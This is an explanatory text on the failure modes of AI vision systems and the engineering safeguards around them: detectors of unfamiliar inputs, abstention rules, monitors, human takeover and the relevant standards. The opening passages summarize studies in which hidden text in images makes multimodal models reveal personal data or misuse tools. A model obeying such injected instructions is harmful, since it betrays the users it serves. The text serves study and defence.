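*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded on 82% of attempts against GPT-4o, 79% against Gemini 2.5, 58% against GPT-5 and 2% against Claude 4.5. The low figure for Claude 4.5 is encouraging but does not prove that the model is safe. The researchers designed the attack on substitute models, so it may have transferred badly to Claude 4.5, and a different attack might do better.

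*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested a more serious outcome, in which an image makes a model reveal personal information or misuse a tool. The user's request was unrelated to the attacker's goal. The attack worked more than 47% of the time on GPT-5.5 and more than 82% of the time on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. A classifier can't fail this way because it can only return a label.

The same attacker could still fool a tumour classifier. Someone who can add faint text to a scan can usually change its pixels too, and a small adversarial change could hide the tumour. But hiding an instruction requires less knowledge, because it takes only a sentence in plain English, whereas an adversarial example takes either many queries or a model similar to the target.

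### Simple geometry

In 2024, researchers reported that leading vision-language models often could not tell whether two circles overlapped or count how many times two lines crossed. The images were clear and people found the questions trivial, so these were learned blind spots that appeared without any attempt to fool the models.

Ramachandran and colleagues found a similar weakness in general models, which did worse than single-task models on every standard vision task in the study. The general models were noticeably worse at geometry, such as judging which parts of a scene are further away, than at naming objects. Reasoning models such as o3 did better at geometry than models that answer immediately.

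Most general models can't draw a depth map, so the researchers asked them many questions about pairs of regions and assembled a map from the answers. This method puts general models at a disadvantage, so they also ran the single-task models under the same restrictions as a control. The comparison covers models from 2024 and early 2025.

Newer models do better on broadly similar tests. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) divides its tasks into three broad groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35%, 60% and 60% on them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 66%, 82% and 84%. The newer model still got about a third of the hardest group wrong. The tasks differ from those of 2024, so these scores don't show whether a current model would still misjudge the circles.

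## How can a narrow system be kept within its limits?

Neither narrow nor broad training removes every blind spot, so designers also limit where a system runs and plan for the cases it can't handle. They first state the operating domain, which determines whether the system should be running at all. A detector then flags unfamiliar inputs, the system may decline to answer, a monitor checks the answers it does give, and a person takes over if any of these steps raises an alarm.

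### Stating the operating domain

Under the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an operating domain can include conditions on place, time or weather, and also on the system itself, including the car's speed and what its sensors can perceive. A domain defined only as "motorways in daylight" would therefore be incomplete, because it leaves out how fast the car may go and how far its cameras must see.

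Each condition also needs something that can check it:

| System | Condition | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | The car is on a motorway | Map and position |
| Driving system | Visibility is at least 200 metres | Camera, but only in part |
| X-ray classifier | The patient is an adult | Hospital record |
| X-ray classifier | The image comes from a tested type of machine | Data stored with the image |

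A system can't enforce a condition that it can't sense. If a situation inside the domain and one outside it produce the same input, the system has to run in both or in neither. Designers can add an input channel that distinguishes the two, shrink the domain until it excludes both, or leave the check to a person.

Car makers often rely on drivers to keep a system within the operating limits given in the manual. Under ISO 21448, a driver who switches the system on outside those limits is misusing it, even if the car can't prevent this. But the standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, so a warning in the manual isn't necessarily enough.

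The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that unless designers carefully restrict how an AI system is deployed, they face a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix. He contrasts roads, where almost anything can turn up, with chess, a closed world in which more computing power overcame the special cases. The attacks on KataGo weaken the part of his argument about closed worlds, because Go is as closed as chess, yet special cases remained despite superhuman play and very deep search.

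### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A format check can reject an image of the wrong size, but it accepts a well-formed image of something the model never learned. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to catch such images. They score each input and flag any that fall below a threshold.

The simplest score is the model's own highest class probability. A classifier turns its raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities, and the detector takes the largest:

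$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad s(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give $s = 0.94$, and raw scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 give $s = 0.51$. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector accepts the first input and flags the second. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced this method in 2017, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) still describes it as the canonical baseline.

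Engineers can set the threshold by scoring 1,000 familiar images and choosing a value just above the 50 lowest scores, so that 95% of familiar images pass. The usual test then measures the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, called the false positive rate at 95%. *AOE* (2026) is one of many papers that report this figure.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports it for a more advanced detector built on CLIP, which compares each image with texts that name things outside the familiar classes. The tests come from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark:

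| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Photographs of similar objects (NINCO) | 60.90% |
| ImageNet photographs | Textures | 18.17% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 other classes) | 60.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 0.00% |

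The detector almost never mistakes a handwritten digit for a photograph of a familiar object, but it can accept more than half of unfamiliar images when they resemble familiar ones. Those similar images are probably the more important case, since a car is more likely to encounter an unusual lorry than a handwritten digit.

False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images are unfamiliar and the detector performs as in the first row. It catches 39 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar images, or 495, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct.

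Detectors for whole scenes can also miss unfamiliar objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that, for object detection, the usual method scores only the objects the system has already found. An overturned trailer that the system never marked as an object gets no score. A widely used benchmark hides this failure because it counts every detection in its unfamiliar images as an error, whether or not an unfamiliar object is there. *FindMeIfYouCan* adds measures from open-set detection, where a system must also locate the unfamiliar objects.

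An input can also look familiar and still cause an error. For example, a system may miss a collapsed lung on an X-ray without a chest drain, even though the image looks much like thousands of others in its training data. An attacker may need to change a familiar image by only a few brightness steps, and one who knows the detector can take its score into account when searching for those changes.

### When to decline an answer

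Even on a familiar input, a system may be too uncertain to answer. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, gives the best point at which to abstain. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$. Let $m$ be the probability of the most likely class:

$$m = \max_y P(y\mid x).$$

If the system gives that class as its answer, it is wrong with probability $1-m$, so its expected cost is $1-m$. Abstaining always costs $c$. The system should therefore abstain when

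$$1-m > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m < 1-c.$$

With $c = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.9. At $m = 0.97$, answering has an expected loss of 0.03, which is better than the loss of 0.1 from abstaining. At $m = 0.8$, answering has an expected loss of 0.2, so abstaining is better.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a version of the rule for other costs. If an error costs $c_{\text{err}}$ and abstaining costs $c_{\text{abs}}$, the system should answer only when $m > 1 - c_{\text{abs}}/c_{\text{err}}$. Doubling both costs doesn't change this threshold, because it depends only on their ratio.

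These formulas treat all errors as equally bad, which can be dangerous. In the fog example, when the image was featureless, the road was clear with probability 0.942. That is above 0.9, so with $c = 0.1$ the rule answers "clear" every time and misses all 60 hidden obstacles. Designers can avoid this by penalizing missed obstacles more than other errors.

The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of its answers on 1,000 unfamiliar images but gets only 700 right. The rule accepts every answer, for a total penalty of 300, when abstaining on all of them would have given a penalty of 100. KataGo was similarly overconfident, estimating its chance of winning at above 99% in games it was about to lose.

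Engineers can correct some overconfidence through calibration, which adjusts the system's stated probabilities to match its measured accuracy. If answers with a stated probability of 0.99 are right 70% of the time, the system can report 0.70 instead. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires knowing whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, true probabilities of 0.93 and 0.98 lead to the same decision.

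Calibration can't fix errors in a hidden subgroup, though. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.99 on each of 1,000 X-rays. It is right for all 980 ordinary patients and for 10 of the 20 untreated ones. Its overall accuracy is 99%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, yet it is wrong for half of the untreated patients. No threshold on the reported probability can separate the two groups, because they have the same score.

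*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that exact class probabilities cannot be known in practice. It favours rules that set thresholds from measured error rates, for instance by minimising errors while keeping abstentions below a fixed share of cases. These rules do not rely on the model's probabilities being accurate, but they still depend on test data that resemble the cases the system will encounter.

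### A monitor that reads another channel

A monitor is a separate component that checks a system while it runs. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one called FAME, which compares the behaviour of a vehicle's AI component with formal specifications and can switch the vehicle to a safe state when it detects a violation. It also logs violations so engineers can improve the model or its specifications. Engineers may be able to verify a simple monitor even when they can't verify the system it checks.

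A monitor's usefulness depends on how many of the main system's errors it catches, and a monitor that is accurate overall may still miss most of them. In an invented example, a camera-based system makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers. A very accurate monitor that uses the same camera may catch only 20 of them, because it tends to fail on the same images. It can catch errors caused by the camera's blind spots only by luck. A less accurate monitor that uses radar may catch 80 of the 100 errors, but if it also flags 2% of the 9,900 correct answers, 198 of its 278 alarms are false.

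A narrow model can check a general model's output at little cost. A tumour classifier trained only on labelled images can't follow an instruction hidden in a scan, so it would probably have detected many of the cancers that GPT-4o missed in the test by Clusmann and colleagues. Some checks need no learning, such as the software library that caught every illegal chess position.

General models can check narrow ones in return. One could have flagged the moving cardboard box that hid two Marines from a person detector. In a car, the main obstacle is slow responses. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) names latency, the delay before a model responds, as one of the most pressing problems for language models in vehicles. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres in that time. A general model is therefore better suited to slower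 jobs, such as reviewing recordings or recognising roadworks far ahead.

In both arrangements, the two models need different weaknesses. If they share a CLIP backbone, one altered image may fool both.

### Handing over to a person

When a car's monitor raises an alarm, a person or another system has to act on it. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a warning one second before impact leaves 30 metres, but the car needs about 56 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. Even a driver who braked instantly would hit the obstacle at about 74 kilometres an hour, and one who took a full second to react would hit it without braking.

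In a 2017 driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers travelling at 70 miles an hour took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from the car when prompted. Drivers busy with another task took longer, and their times varied more. There was no emergency, so the longest times partly reflect drivers who saw no reason to hurry.

For a car at speed $v$, with takeover time $t$ and braking at rate $a$, the warning has to come at a distance of at least

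$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $v = 30$ metres a second and $a = 8$ metres per second squared, this gives:

| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Total distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds | 57 metres | 113 metres |
| 5 seconds | 150 metres | 206 metres |
| 25.7 seconds | 771 metres | 827 metres |

If fog limits the view to 50 metres, none of these handovers can work at 30 metres a second. To give a driver five seconds, the car could go no faster than about 32 kilometres an hour. It therefore has to slow down as visibility falls, before it detects any obstacle.

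How much warning a driver can expect depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the driver watches the road throughout and may have to notice the problem without help. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must be ready to take over. ISO 21448 requires this person to respond "within a time span appropriate for the defined non-driving occupation", but the definition gives no number of seconds. At Level 4, the system must bring the car to a safe condition without relying on a driver to react.

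People may also be slow to take over because they trust the system too much. Brooks writes that people who watch an AI system do one task immediately assume it is competent at related tasks, and usually overestimate it badly. A driver whose car has handled a hundred sunny motorway trips may not expect it to fail in fog.

When a classifier abstains on an X-ray, the radiologist usually has a longer queue to read but doesn't have to respond within seconds. If the classifier abstains on 10% of 400 images a day and each takes three minutes to read, the extra work is two hours a day. Chow's $c$ should include this work, and it rises if tired staff start making more mistakes. In surgery, a warning about bleeding may be useful only within seconds, so the surgeon's problem is closer to the driver's.

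The person also needs information that the system lacked. A driver can look through the windscreen and a doctor can examine the patient. A remote operator who watches the car's own camera feed has the same sensor blind spots as the car.

### What the standards and the law ask for

Of the main texts on these measures, only ISO 21448 clearly requires a search for unknown failures:

| Text | What it asks for | Search for unknown failures | Status |
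|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Not in this article | Law, with postponed dates |
| ISO 21448 | No unreasonable risk from a system that works as built | Yes | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for the AI parts of a vehicle | Through ISO 21448, which it extends | Voluntary specification |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks | Nothing, as it defines terms and describes defences | No | Voluntary reference |

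Voluntary standards can still become binding in practice, for example if a contract requires them.

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup and fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples.

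The article does not specify a minimum accuracy or a required test. It leaves the measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies more time to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. The regulation cites delays in the technical standards companies need in order to comply as one reason for the change. Systems already on the market by those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities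 must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 15 of the Act doesn't apply directly to a system like Tesla's FSD, because cars belong to a part of Annex I whose products the Act leaves mainly to their own sector's laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to that part too.

ISO 21448 deals with cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, for instance because a camera can't perceive an obstacle. Its remedies include changing the system, restricting its functions and handing control to someone else. It divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Clause 11 covers the unknown scenarios. The draft *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2021) called the unknown hazardous ones "Area 3". A company has to produce test results for these scenarios and an evaluation of the remaining risk.

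Nobody can list unknown scenarios in advance, so the company has to estimate how often they would occur. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, describes the aim as proving that further unknown and unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely. Long test drives are one way to estimate how common they are. By the $3/n$ rule for clean tests, showing that a hazardous event happens less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours of driving without one. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving around the clock would need 125 days.

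The standard lets the company set the acceptable rate, which it might derive from accident statistics. It was unclear how far the standard required figures at all, so Putze (2023) made this the central question of *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* and suggested improvements.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 to AI components, including AI that serves as a safety monitor. Its introduction states that detailed requirements are not possible because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes fast. Each project has to build its own argument that its system is safe enough, and keep re-evaluating it with data from cars on the road. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that weaknesses found in operation should lead to new safety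 requirements. Data from operation can reveal unknown failures, but only after customers have encountered them.

Critics see gaps in the specification. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification relies on somebody having already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and says nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* finds both ISO documents incomplete for language models in vehicles. ISO has already marked the specification for revision.

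Attacks fall largely outside these safety standards. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. Vassilev and colleagues intend the NIST taxonomy to give such standards a common language. Separating safety from security is awkward for a system that reads road signs. The search for unknown hazards clearly covers a weather-damaged sign, but a different team working from a different standard may be responsible for a deliberately altered one, even if the model misreads both for the same reason.
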